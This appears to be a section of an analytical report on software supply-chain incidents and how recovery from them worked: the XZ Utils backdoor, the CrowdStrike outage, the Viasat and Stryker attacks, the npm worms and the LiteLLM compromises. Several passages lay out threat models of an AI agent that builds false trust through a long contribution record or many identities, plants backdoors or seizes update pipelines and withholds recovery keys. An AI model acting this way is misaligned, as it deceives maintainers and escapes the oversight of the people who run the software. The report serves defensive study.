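A match proves that the suspect compiler corresponds to its published source. People still have to read that source, because a backdoor written openly in it would appear in both files. The proof holds only if T does not carry a matching backdoor, compilation gives the same output each time, and the machine running the comparison has not been compromised. T may have other faults if they do not affect this compilation. A mismatch is weaker evidence, because a harmless difference, such as a date stored in the file, can cause one. The check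 would have found nothing wrong in the XZ Utils case, because the compilers were sound.

### Half a second

Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, was running Debian's unstable edition when he noticed that remote logins were using a surprising amount of processor time. He had also seen errors from Valgrind, a tool that looks for memory faults. A failed login that had taken 0.299 seconds now took 0.807. Freund traced the delay to hidden code that searched the login program's memory as it started (*backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, 2024).

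Freund is not a security researcher, as he pointed out. He first thought that someone had tampered with Debian's package, then found the same code in the project's own releases. He did not report it to the project, because its maintainer appeared to be involved.

Red Hat's distributions had begun to show Valgrind errors by 4 March, and an ordinary bug report about them helped the attacker, Jia Tan, improve the backdoor. Jia Tan, who was responsible for fixing such faults, committed a fake fix on 8 March and released version 5.6.1 the next day with an updated backdoor that no longer caused the errors.

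According to Red Hat, Freund wrote to Debian's security team on 27 March, a day earlier than in Cox's timeline. Forty-eight organisations then coordinated their response, and Freund published his findings on 29 March.

### Which distributions shipped it

Most Linux distributions offer a development edition, which gets new versions first, and a stable edition, which changes slowly. The compromised releases had reached mainly development editions. In Debian, 5.6.0 entered the unstable edition on 26 February and testing on 5 March. Bonaccorso's advisory (2024) also lists Debian's experimental edition as affected, and Bonaccorso knew of no affected stable version. *openSUSE addresses supply chain attack against xz compression library* (Meissner, 2024) reports that openSUSE's Tumbleweed and MicroOS, which both update continuously, carried the compromised software from 7 to 28 March. Kali Linux,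 which security testers use, had it from 26 to 29 March.

Fedora shipped the backdoored version in Rawhide, its development edition. Red Hat (2024) also found two affected packages in the beta of Fedora 40, though the backdoor did not appear to work there. No version of Red Hat's commercial system contained it. Alpine Linux's *Backdoor found in xz package source* reports affected packages in Alpine's development edition, where the login program lacked the connection to systemd that the attack needed. Przymus and Durieux know of no case of anyone using the backdoor.

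### How much the delay helped, and how much was luck

The delay between development and stable editions kept the backdoor off most servers for 32 days. Whether it would have done so for good depends on how long testers need to find something nobody has told them to look for. Suppose they take M days on average, with the same chance of success each day. The chance that they find it before a stable release D days later is then

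1 − e^(−D/M)

Fedora 40 and the next long-term version of Ubuntu were due in late April, about 60 days after the first backdoored release of XZ Utils. If the chance of detection is the same every day and detection takes 30 days on average, the chance of finding the backdoor within those 60 days is 86 per cent. If the average is 296 days, which is how long the SolarWinds backdoor went unnoticed, the chance is 18 per cent. Debian's next stable edition came out in August 2025, and by then the chance would have been 83 per cent even with the 296-day average. A long delay before release can therefore make up for slow detection, provided that people use the development edition in the meantime and the backdoor has some effect they could notice.

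In this case the effect was a half-second delay. If the hidden code had searched memory more efficiently, Freund might have had no reason to investigate. To find the backdoor, he also had to be running a development edition, care about small delays, and know how to trace one through a program he had not written. Fedora 40 was lucky too. The forum post *Attention* relays a Fedora developer's explanation that the vulnerable package was in testing only briefly, and that the distribution then became safe "accidentally" by switching off the feature the backdoor relied on.

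The attacker may also have been unlucky. On 29 February a developer proposed that systemd stop loading the XZ library, as part of routine work to reduce its dependencies. The project accepted the change on 5 March, and it would apparently have defeated the attack once distributions adopted it. Cox reports speculation that Jia Tan knew the change was coming and hurried, which would help explain the mistakes, but nobody has confirmed this.

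Luck therefore decided that someone found the backdoor in March. The delay decided that in March it was still mostly on test machines.

### Taking the project back

GitHub suspended Jia Tan's account and also that of Collin, the rightful owner, who was locked out until 2 April. But Collin had never shared access to the main website or his own code server. He removed the web address that pointed to the pages Jia Tan controlled, stopped forwarding the project's mail to Jia Tan, and moved the project back to where it had been hosted before.

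Distributions could act without waiting for him. Debian returned to version 5.4.5 on 28 March, and two days later halted its builds to reinstall the build machines. Red Hat reinstalled all its machines that had run the affected versions of Fedora.

Going back to an older version such as 5.4.5 still required some trust in Jia Tan. Collin's last release before the attack was 5.4.1, so Jia Tan had evidently produced 5.4.5 too. In his later review, Collin found the 5.4 series sound and dated the first preparation for the backdoor to January 2024. He published the finished review and clean releases on 29 May, two months after the discovery.

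### An AI contributor with a good record

An AI agent could take the same path, fixing small bugs and translating manuals until people came to rely on it and gave it more access. How much should a good record count in its favour?

A long record of good contributions is weak evidence of honesty if a patient attacker would build the same record. Suppose that one in every 1,000 newcomers to open-source projects is an attacker who never gives up, and that one honest newcomer in ten is still contributing two years later. Of 1,000 newcomers, about 100 honest contributors and the attacker would remain, so the attacker's share would rise from 0.1 to about 1 per cent. It rises because the attacker has more reason to stay. These figures are invented, and real attackers also lose interest or make mistakes. But if an AI system ran ten such identities among the 1,000, they would make up about one in eleven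 of those who stayed.

Cheap labour matters most here, because Jia Tan spent about two years and five months on the campaign, while an AI system could attempt the same in many projects at once. Przymus and Durieux warn that language models can generate believable contributions and so build false credibility. They propose crediting automated changes to the tool rather than to a person, which would work only if contributors disclosed the tool. An AI account's record also belongs to the account rather than the model, and the developer may replace the model, so two years of good work could be evidence about a model that no longer runs.

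An attacker could use additional identities to pose as the impatient users, as apparently happened here, and also as the second reviewer. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) argues that requiring two of three parties to approve a release would have forced Jia Tan to compromise a second key or get the backdoor past another party's inspection. This analysis is theoretical and assumes that the parties are really separate. Debian's maintainers meet in person and check identity documents before signing each other's keys, which an AI system could not do by itself. It could still pay or trick someone into doing it, and Lins and colleagues note that attackers can steal identities and bribe their holders. Participants at a 2025 summit on government software supply chains also thought it mattered who is behind the software, according to *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026).

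Extra labour would not necessarily speed up the process. Jia Tan took 14 months to go from a first patch to commit access, and the pace depended on Collin. Patience also would not give a maintainer power over distributions, which can refuse a release or build it differently, or over a server that the owner has kept to himself. The bad code also has to run on other people's machines to be useful, and somebody there may notice it. A more skilled attacker could make that less likely, for example by avoiding the half-second delay or keeping the code inactive until it reached stable editions. Jia Tan's campaign is therefore weak evidence that testers would catch a more skilled attacker.

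### Authority, permissions, time and recovery

Jia Tan first gained the trust of the project's maintainer, who gave Tan commit access. Tan later gained release rights, control of the project's contacts and website, and influence over outside tests. The backdoor would have let the holder of one secret key bypass the login checks on servers that installed it.

The attack went unnoticed for 32 days after the first malicious release on 24 February 2024, until Freund wrote to Debian. That was 453 days after Jia Tan first gained the ability to change the source, in December 2022. The second period is so much longer because Collin, a tired maintainer accepting help, had granted that access openly and had every right to do so. There was no unauthorised change to find until Jia Tan misused the access.

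Distributions restored good software by returning to an earlier version. GitHub suspended Jia Tan's account, and Collin rebuilt the project from a website and code server that the attacker had never controlled.

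## CrowdStrike, Viasat and Stryker: when the repair cannot reach the machines

Linux distributions undid the XZ Utils backdoor by publishing an older version, which machines installed like any other update. This kind of repair works only if a machine can still start, connect and accept what its publisher sends. In July 2024 a faulty file from the security company CrowdStrike left millions of Windows computers unable to start. Two attacks caused similar trouble. In February 2022 hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network owned by the US company Viasat, and in March 2026 intruders erased tens of thousands of computers and phones at Stryker. The harmful commands ran for hours at most, but repairs took between 11 days and two months.

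### A faulty file that passed every test

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, looks for signs of intrusion on a computer. The part installed on each machine, called the sensor, runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system. It loads early in the start-up process so that malware can't start before it. When an ordinary program has a serious error, Windows closes it, but a serious error in the kernel stops the whole machine.

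According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company updated the sensor in two ways. New versions of the program went to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters, then to all customers, who could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Content files, which list patterns of suspicious behaviour, went to all customers at once so that CrowdStrike could respond quickly to new attacks.

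In February 2024, version 7.11 of CrowdStrike's Windows sensor added a way to detect attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The patterns for this feature had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to match against them. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why the tests missed the mismatch. The test patterns and the first four patterns released to customers had a wildcard in the 21st field, which matches anything, so the sensor never looked for a 21st value. On 19 July, a new pattern required a specific value in that field. An automatic checker approved the pattern because it, too, was written as if the sensor supplied 21 values. On customers' machines, the sensor read past the end of its list into memory it could not use, and Windows crashed.

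CrowdStrike had released the file partly because the four earlier patterns had worked. But none of them had used the 21st field, so their success was no evidence that the new file was safe. Microsoft's certification of the sensor could not have caught the problem either, because the certification covered each version only with the content files that existed at the time.

### 78 minutes to withdraw, 11 days to repair

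CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. By then it had crashed more than eight million devices, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Microsoft estimated 8.5 million.

Machines that came online after the withdrawal were safe, but those that already had the file often crashed each time they started. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* gave manual instructions for machines that couldn't stay online long enough to receive the correction. Some machines downloaded it between crashes after repeated restarts. On the rest, somebody had to delete the file after starting Windows in safe mode or from its recovery environment, a small separate system that does not load the sensor. This took minutes per machine but usually had to be done in person.

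Disk encryption slowed the repairs. Many companies encrypt their computers' disks with BitLocker, a Windows feature, so that a thief cannot read them. When a computer starts normally, a chip inside it releases the key. Starting it another way often requires a 48-digit recovery key, so that a thief cannot use the recovery system to reach the files. Companies tend to keep these recovery keys in a central directory. If the directory's own servers had crashed, staff had to repair those first, using keys stored somewhere else.

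Operators can't work on a cloud server in person, but they can control it from outside Windows. If a server crashes, they can detach its disk, attach it to a working server and delete the faulty file there. CrowdStrike's statement linked to instructions for automating the repair on Google's cloud.

Many machines were back within hours, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024). The company's chief executive, George Kurtz, said that over 97 per cent of Windows sensors were online on 25 July, and by the evening of 29 July the number online was about 99 per cent of the number before the update. These figures include sensors on machines that never crashed, so they overstate how many of the broken machines had recovered. The number online also normally varies by about 1 per cent from week to week. Since there were more sensors in total than the 8.5 million machines that crashed,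 a variation of that size could hide more than 85,000 machines that were still down. Even by this generous measure, recovery took about 200 times as long as withdrawing the update.

The repair would have taken much longer if CrowdStrike had had to do it alone. If half of the 8.5 million machines each needed 15 minutes of a technician's time, the work would have taken just over a million hours, or two weeks of full-time work for about 13,000 people. Customers' own staff could divide this work among themselves because they were already near the machines.

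### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft changed

By August 2024, CrowdStrike had corrected the number of fields and made the sensor check that a value exists before reading it. It had also begun releasing content files in stages, with a pause after each to look for problems, and had given customers control over when and where to install them.

Microsoft now requires security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually and monitor the effects, as SecurityWeek reported in June 2025. It has also been working to let security products run outside the kernel, where a similar fault would usually crash only the product. Selected companies were due to receive a private preview in July 2025. Microsoft already required kernel drivers to be signed and tested, but Pavel Yosifovich, a Windows architecture trainer, told Cybersecurity Dive that this is "not bulletproof". In late 2025 Microsoft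 was still reporting progress on the wider programme, so many machines probably still had third-party security software in the kernel as 2026 began.

The change most relevant to recovery is Quick Machine Recovery, which Microsoft released for Windows 11 in 2025. If a computer with this feature enabled keeps failing to start, it opens the recovery environment, connects to the internet and looks for a fix from Microsoft's update service. That could have spared technicians many visits in 2024. But if an AI system had taken over the update service, the recovery environment would download its repairs from that system, and owners would again need someone to plug in a USB stick.

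### What a staged rollout can and cannot catch

Suppose a publisher with one million machines sends each release to 1 per cent of them and waits 24 hours before sending it to the rest. A faulty release would then affect at most 10,000 machines, provided the fault appears within that time and the publisher stops the rollout. A staged rollout would very probably have caught CrowdStrike's fault, because the sensor crashed the next time Windows reported the relevant kind of activity. However, the publisher has to count machines that go silent, because a crashed computer cannot report the crash.

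Some faults affect only a few machines. If a fault appears on a share *p* of machines during the wait, independently of one another, the chance that at least one of *n* machines in the first group shows it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With 10,000 machines in the group, a fault that affects one machine in 1,000 is almost certain to appear. A fault that affects one in 100,000 has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing, but it would break only about ten machines in the whole fleet.

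If a change is designed to stay dormant at first, *p* is zero during that time, and the first group won't reveal it however large the group is. If it stays dormant for a month, nearly all of the million machines will have it before any of them behaves oddly. The SolarWinds backdoor stayed dormant for 12 to 14 days. A publisher could hold every release for longer than that, but customers would go without security fixes during the delay, and an attacker who knew the schedule could wait longer still. The trigger could also be something that never happens in the first group, such as connecting to a particular company's network. Inspecting the code might reveal such a trigger, but watching the first group run it would not.

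The publisher also decides whether to use stages. An AI system with full control of the pipeline could send a release to everyone at once, as CrowdStrike did with its content files. Staged rollout therefore protects customers well against a publisher's mistakes but offers little protection against someone who has taken over the pipeline, unless customers' machines enforce their own delay.

### Viasat: commands that cut off the modems

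In 2021, Viasat bought KA-SAT, a satellite network that provides broadband in Europe. Skylogic, a subsidiary of the satellite company Eutelsat, still ran the ground equipment. On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers disabled much of the network's consumer service. The US and European governments later linked the attackers to Russia.

Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) explains that the attackers got in through a misconfigured VPN, which lets staff connect from outside. They reached the part of the network used to manage modems and sent legitimate management commands to a large number of them at once. The commands overwrote data in the modems' flash memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off. A researcher writing on the blog Reversemode (2022) compared the memory of an attacked modem with that of a working one and found a destructive pattern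 where the working modem had usable data.

Viasat said in March 2022 that it had no evidence that the attackers had used its update process. Its security chief, Mark Colaluca, gave a different account at the Black Hat conference the following year. According to The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*, he said the attackers had accessed a server that delivered software updates to modems, which let them install the destructive program. He also said Viasat still didn't know how they had got into the VPN. The later account is probably better informed, because the investigation was still under way when Viasat made its first statement. Either way, the modems accepted the commands because they came from a trusted system.

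The overwritten data included what the modems needed to join the network, so an affected modem could no longer receive a repair over the satellite link. Colaluca put the number of modems knocked offline at 40,000 to 45,000. Some customers' modems received repairs remotely. A factory reset could restore the others, but Viasat found it quicker to send replacements, and by 30 March it had shipped nearly 30,000 to its distributors. Thousands of the affected modems never came back into service.

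The attackers also tried to prevent recovery. They took over thousands of other modems and used them to flood the network with traffic, so customers trying to restore a modem couldn't get it online. When Viasat blocked the flood, the attackers switched to disrupting particular terminals. Nobody was working against CrowdStrike's technicians, but people trying to recover a pipeline from an AI system might face an opponent that watches each repair and responds to it.

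The attack also cut the German company Enercon off from its wind turbines. Reuters' *Satellite outage knocks out thousands of Enercon's wind turbines* (2022) reported that the company had lost remote monitoring and control of 5,800 turbines in central Europe, with a combined capacity of 11 gigawatts. According to Evwind, a wind-industry news site, the turbines kept generating electricity because they could regulate themselves without the link. Colaluca said Viasat had not known that a large wind farm depended on its service. Viasat sold through distributors and rarely dealt with the modems' users, so it could not easily tell which repairs were most urgent.

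Modern Power Systems reports that Enercon replaced damaged modems at the wind farms and moved some farms to mobile networks instead. By 19 April, 54 days after the attack, Enercon had reconnected more than 95 per cent of the affected turbines, according to Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online*. Viasat eventually moved the service to infrastructure it had largely rebuilt from scratch.

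### Stryker: erased by its own management console

Stryker makes surgical robots, implants, hospital beds and defibrillators. On 11 March 2026, its employees in several countries found that their work devices had been erased overnight. Intruders had used the erase command in Intune, Microsoft's device-management service. Companies normally use this command when an employee loses a laptop or leaves the company.

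Stryker at first described a disruption to its Microsoft systems. It then contributed to a CISA alert that cited the attack and warned about the misuse of device-management software. The most detailed public account is a report by the news site BleepingComputer, reposted by Fixed Intel. A source familiar with the attack told the site that the intruder compromised an administrator's account, created a new account with the highest level of rights, and erased nearly 80,000 devices between 05:00 and 08:00 UTC. Some employees who had enrolled their own phones in Intune lost personal data.

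The published figures differ widely:

| Figure | Where it comes from | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 laptops, plus other computers and phones | Stryker's chief executive, Kevin Lobo, speaking to investors | Confirmed by the company, which gave no total for all devices |
| Nearly 80,000 devices | BleepingComputer's unnamed source | Plausible, and compatible with Lobo's figure |
| More than 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices | The attackers | Unconfirmed |

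Lobo gave his figure on a call recorded in Stryker's *Q1 2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). The Record's *FBI takes down leak sites tied to Iran’s Ministry of Intelligence* also reports the attackers' number as fact. The attackers also claimed to have stolen 50 terabytes of data. The Record reports that they posted stolen company information online, but BleepingComputer reports that investigators found no sign of data leaving the network.

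A group calling itself Handala claimed the attack, and the US Justice Department attributes the group's websites to Iran's intelligence ministry. On 19 March the department announced that it had seized four of the ministry's web addresses, but CP24 (2026) reports that the group quickly restored its site. Seizing part of an intruder's equipment achieves little if the intruder can replace it, and Handala was used to replacing accounts and addresses, having lost dozens before.

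The Justice Department called the incident a "destructive malware attack", but Intune can erase a device without malware. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) at first said there was no malware. On 23 March the company added that investigators had found a malicious file, which the intruder had used to run commands and hide activity, but which could not spread. It also said that staff had acted quickly to "regain access" and remove the intruder. This wording suggests that Stryker had lost control of some of its own systems for a time, though it has not said which ones or for how long. Such a loss would bring the incident closer to lock-in than the CrowdStrike outage.

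Stryker could not make products for almost three weeks. It was fully operational again in the week of 1 April, and on 9 April it told the US financial regulator that it had restored manufacturing, ordering and distribution, according to MedTech Dive. These dates are for the business as a whole and do not show when every employee had a working laptop.

Patients were better protected than the company's offices. Stryker ran its connected hospital products on separate systems, several of them in Amazon's and Google's clouds, and reported that none were affected. Many hospitals had its implants in stock, so a lot of surgery went ahead. But Stryker had to reschedule some operations that needed custom implants, and some Maryland hospitals cut their connections to the company as a precaution. Prosecutors wrote that clinicians there had to rely on radio and verbal descriptions, and that the attack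 had in some cases interfered with emergency care. Some of this harm may therefore have come from hospitals disconnecting working systems because they couldn't be sure the systems were safe.

Besides the second approval, CISA recommends limiting which devices each administrator can act on. That would cap the damage from one stolen account, much as a staged rollout confines a bad update to the first group of machines. But an intruder who can create new administrators might get around the limit, unless changes to administrators' roles also need a second approval.

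### What the repairs depended on

All three recoveries depended on something that the harmful command could not reach. In CrowdStrike's case this was mainly a second way to start the computer. The hardware was sound, the rest of Windows was intact, and deleting one file fixed the problem. An attacker who controlled the same kernel software could have damaged the recovery environment too, since it is usually on the same disk. Booting from a USB stick would still have worked on most computers, unless the attacker had also changed the firmware, the built-in code that starts a machine before the operating system loads.

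Requiring a recovery key keeps thieves out of a laptop but can also shut out its owner. A company that keeps its only copies of the keys in an online directory depends on that directory to repair its laptops. If an AI system controlled both the updates and the directory, it could break the machines and withhold the keys. Staff could then erase the disks and reinstall clean software, but they would lose any data that wasn't backed up. Keeping a printed or offline copy of the most important keys prevents this for the machines they unlock and takes little effort, though someone has to keep the copy up to date and safe from thieves.

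Viasat's customers had no other practical way to start their modems, so they needed replacement modems and someone to install them. Replacing 30,000 modems was feasible, but replacing 8.5 million computers would not have been, and manufacturers might have taken months to produce that many. Enercon's use of mobile networks was cheaper because it restored the connection without repairing the modems.

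To recover, Stryker first had to get its management service back. Companies can use Intune to set up erased laptops as well as to erase them, but they have to remove the intruder first, or the intruder could erase the machines again. As with the SolarWinds victims' login systems, it helped that the cloud's operator was still willing to help the owners. At half an hour per laptop, the earlier figure for reinstalling a computer, 40,000 laptops would take 100 technicians five weeks.

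Recovery would be hardest for devices that are difficult to visit, have no spares and can receive updates by only one route. Sensors on the seabed and equipment at remote power stations come close to this. A separate way to start and repair such devices has to exist before the attack, because there may be no way to add one afterwards.

### Authority, permissions, time and recovery

CrowdStrike already had the authority to change software in the kernel of its customers' machines, and its faulty file changed no permissions. The underlying mistake went unnoticed for 142 days after the release of version 7.11. The crashes, however, were obvious immediately, and CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Customers' staff then restored many of the machines by hand.

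At Viasat, the attackers gained access to the VPN and then to the systems that managed modems. They overwrote data that the modems needed to connect, but are not known to have changed anyone's permissions. Colaluca dated the attackers' first login to about 5 p.m. Turin time on 23 February, about 11 hours before Viasat and Skylogic staff noticed hostile traffic. Customers got back online mostly with replacement modems, and Viasat rebuilt the network behind the modems.

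Stryker's intruder reportedly started with one administrator's account and used it to create another with full rights. The erasures lasted three hours, and employees noticed during or soon after them, when their devices went blank. It is unclear how long the intruder had been inside before that. Stryker regained access with help from outside specialists, removed the intruder and had its operations running again about three weeks later.

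## The npm worms of 2025 and 2026: stolen publishing rights that spread themselves

Erasing Stryker's devices gave the intruder no power over other companies, but attackers on npm, the main package registry for the programming language JavaScript, have found a way to make one break-in lead to the next. Since September 2025 they have released a series of worms, programs that copy themselves from victim to victim without a person directing them. These worms, of which Shai-Hulud is the best known, spread by stealing the right to publish software.

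### From one installation to the next release

A JavaScript program often relies on hundreds of small packages written by other people. The developer lists a few of them, and npm's installer downloads those and everything they depend on. Keyv, a library for storing data, gets 154 million downloads a week, and 1,703 other packages depend on it, according to the Russian news item *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026).

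The cycle starts when a developer installs an infected package. The package's installation script runs with the developer's permissions, so it can read any file the developer can, and one of those files may hold a token for publishing to npm. The worm takes the token, looks up which packages the developer maintains, adds itself to each and publishes new versions. The registry accepts them because the token is genuine. When another publisher installs one of these versions, the cycle repeats. *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) points out that the attacker has nothing more to do after the initial compromise.

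The worms also send cloud passwords, GitHub tokens and login keys to the attacker, and these credentials keep working after the registry removes the bad versions.

### The waves so far

The first wave compromised more than 500 packages in September 2025, by CISA's count. Outside developers and security companies raised the alarm. GitHub, which owns npm, removed the packages and blocked uploads that matched the malware. A second version in November hit about 800 packages and published victims' secrets in more than 25,000 public GitHub repositories. If it could neither steal credentials nor spread, it tried to delete the user's files. Neither wave had a single exposure time, because bad versions appeared and disappeared over several days.

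A campaign that the attackers called Mini Shai-Hulud began on 29 April 2026. heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* (2026) reports that the security company Socket suspects a group called TeamPCP. According to NewMaxx's *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (2026), the campaign reached TanStack, a popular family of tools for building websites, on 11 May and spread from 42 TanStack packages to at least 169 packages by the next day.

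In August a related worm, ChainDrop, started from keyv's release process. The Russian account lists 2,212 bad releases of 444 packages, and Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, puts their combined reach at two billion installs a month. The security company Aikido counted far more packages, over 1,300 (TechRadar, *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*). ChainDrop picked up its commands from the public Ethereum blockchain, where no hosting company can take them down, and wrote itself into the settings of AI coding assistants to survive a clean-up.

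Not every attempt spread widely. Woollacott (2026), in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, reports that in September 2026 Aikido found a known Shai-Hulud payload in only four package releases, after a gap of 111 days.

Some versions can also start erasing files when the owner revokes a stolen token. NewMaxx describes this behavior in the May wave, and *Shai-Hulud прошёл через парадный вход. Официальный Tensorlake стал червём* (Antipov, 2026) describes it in the official Tensorlake package in October. In May, Socket advised replacing all secrets immediately, starting with npm tokens. With this malware, it would be safer to switch off the infected machine first, so that it cannot erase anything, and then revoke its tokens from another computer, although the delay gives the thief slightly longer to use them.

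### How TanStack's release job published the malware

TanStack used what npm calls trusted publishing, so it had no stored publishing token to steal. When TanStack's release job runs on GitHub's servers, GitHub issues it a short-lived token, which npm accepts as proof that the request comes from the right job. The attacker still obtained one of these tokens, and TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026) explains how.

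On the morning of 11 May, the attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code. An automatic job built each proposed change to measure the size of the finished program. It ran on outsiders' proposals without anyone's approval, so it ran the attacker's code. TanStack had given the job read-only permissions for this reason, but that limit did not apply to the cache, a store of downloaded components that the release job also used. The attacker's code put altered components there at 11:29 UTC. Two minutes later, the attacker removed the changes from the proposal and closed it.

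At 19:15 a maintainer merged somebody else's harmless fix, which started the release job. The job loaded the altered components, and the malware among them read the short-lived token from the computer's memory and used it to publish directly to npm. The tests had failed and the job had skipped its own publishing step, but npm could not distinguish the malware's upload from one made by the job. A second run did the same, and within six minutes there were 84 malicious versions of 42 packages.

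*TanStack shipped a postmortem for the 42-package npm compromise* (GDS K S, 2026) observes that the packages even had valid provenance records. The records correctly showed that the packages came from TanStack's release job, but not that the job had been running an outsider's code. The attacker had also signed the malicious change with the invented identity "claude", presumably because developers are used to seeing an AI agent's name on routine work.

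An outside researcher reported the attack 20 to 30 minutes after the first release. TanStack credits two different people in different parts of its account, but neither worked for TanStack. It had no alerts on its own releases. It also could not withdraw most of the packages, because npm forbids withdrawing a package that others depend on, so that a publisher cannot break thousands of programs by deleting a small library. In May, TanStack could therefore only attach warnings, which it did after an hour and 43 minutes, and wait for npm's staff to remove the files. GDS K S puts the removals between 22:13 and 23:55 UTC, so the files were available for roughly three to four and a half hours.

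TanStack thinks it was lucky because the malware broke the tests, which made the attack conspicuous, and reused published attack code that researchers recognised. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) also describes the attack as a combination of known weaknesses. An AI system that wrote new code for each release would give researchers less to recognise.

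### OpenAI replaces its signing certificates

The malicious packages reached the computers of two OpenAI employees. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the malware took a limited number of credentials from source repositories that those employees could read. The repositories also held signing certificates for OpenAI's phone, Mac and Windows apps. OpenAI found no altered software and no misuse of the certificates, but decided to replace them all.

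A thief with the Mac signing key could have made a fake ChatGPT app that appeared to come from OpenAI. But to open normally on a Mac, the app would also need notarisation, a separate approval from Apple. OpenAI arranged to block new notarisations under the old certificate, so it could leave the certificate valid until 12 June, 30 days after the announcement. Cancelling it at once could have stopped people from opening genuine copies for the first time. The delay gave users time to move to newly signed versions through the apps' own updater.

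Apple's separate approval gave OpenAI time, and OpenAI delivered the replacement through its own update pipeline. If the attacker had also taken over the updater, OpenAI would have had to persuade users to download the apps again from its website.

The packages reached Grafana Labs as well as OpenAI. Grafana's *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) traces a ransom incident to the same compromise and finds that the incident stayed within the company's GitHub environment.

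### LiteLLM and the key that nobody revoked

LiteLLM is an open-source program that passes requests to many companies' AI models, so it often holds the keys to its users' accounts with all of them. Attackers published malicious versions of it in March 2026. In its *Security Update*, the company behind LiteLLM said it suspected that the attackers had compromised a maintainer's account on PyPI, the package registry for the programming language Python. The company rebuilt its release pipeline with isolated environments and stricter checks.

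*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) explains why this did not prevent a second compromise in October. On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM published a settings file containing the master key to an internal platform for AI agents. Staff soon noticed, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation. But they never revoked the master key, so it still worked when someone used it 136 days later.

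The platform was an experiment that let AI agents propose changes to code. The GitHub token it used for this belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, so the attacker who opened the platform on 10 October could change any of the organisation's repositories, not just propose changes. Within hours, the attacker had used this access to collect tokens belonging to two engineers.

A LiteLLM release normally needed an engineer to start it and a special account, tied to a physical device in the office, to approve it. That week the company had relaxed the rule to release fixes faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. On 21 October the attacker pointed the release process at a lookalike repository, started a release with one engineer's token and approved it with another's. Jensen and Wang admit that the stricter rule might not have stopped the attack, since an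 owner's token could have switched it off. But it would at least have forced the attacker to do something more conspicuous.

According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), the bad version reached PyPI at 11:39 UTC. Lidor Machluf of the security company Upwind reported it 27 minutes later, just after five in the morning in California. LiteLLM learned of it shortly before six, local time. PyPI blocked the version at 13:23 UTC, but the container images, which package the program ready to run, stayed up until 14:20 because staff had to wake the people who could remove them.

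The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. Many were probably automatic, and some may not have harmed anyone. But within four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing which AI models could be accessed with stolen cloud credentials.

This time LiteLLM assumed that everything had been compromised. It removed all but one member from its GitHub organisation and cut the links that let the organisation publish to registries (The Hacker News, *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, 2026). It then began revoking all its tokens. It replaced its image-signing key on 23 October and has signed releases without a stored key since 15 November (LiteLLM, 2026). That leaves no stored signing key to steal, but the October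 attacker didn't need to steal one because the company's own pipeline signed the release.

### Microsoft's Agent Framework, four weeks later

On 17 November 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building AI agents, 33 minutes apart. PyPI blocked both. The Hacker News' *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (2026) reported the next day that it was not publicly known how the attackers had obtained the right to publish. LiteLLM's maintainers knew the route their attackers had used and could close it, but a publisher that doesn't know the route has to treat every credential that could have led to a release as stolen.

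The malware ran whenever Python started on an infected machine, even if no program used the toolkit. Besides copying stored credentials, it requested new ones from Microsoft's cloud in the machine's name. Owners had to clean the machine before replacing any credentials, because malware left in place could request more. CISA told SolarWinds victims to rebuild machines before changing passwords for the same reason.

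The published accounts describe neither this malware nor LiteLLM's as a worm. But a thief can use stolen publishing rights by hand, so such a compromise can still lead to others, though more slowly.

### Are bad releases up for months or hours?

These cases involve popular packages that security companies watch closely. In larger samples, malicious packages used to stay available for much longer. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020), by Ohm, Plate and colleagues, studied 174 malicious packages from 2015 to 2019 and found that they were available for 209 days on average before anyone publicly reported them, and the longest for more than three years.

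Registries now respond much faster once they receive a report. According to PyPI's review of 2025, staff dealt with 66 per cent of more than 2,000 malware reports within four hours and 92 per cent within a day. These times exclude the period before a package was reported. In November 2025 the security engineer William Woodruff looked at ten well-known attacks from start to finish and found that eight had lasted less than a week.

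The latest cases are shorter still. *Hackers Compromise Ethersphere's bee-js and Swarm Desktop to Deliver Wallet-Stealing Malware* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes one of them, an attack on Ethersphere, which makes software for a decentralised storage network.

| Bad release in 2026 | Where people got it | Time exposed |
|---|---|---|
| TanStack, 11 May | npm | About 3 to 4½ hours |
| LiteLLM, 21 October | PyPI | 1 hour 44 minutes |
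| LiteLLM images, 21 October | Container registries | 2 hours 34 minutes |
| Ethersphere's bee-js library, 9 November | npm | About 75 minutes |
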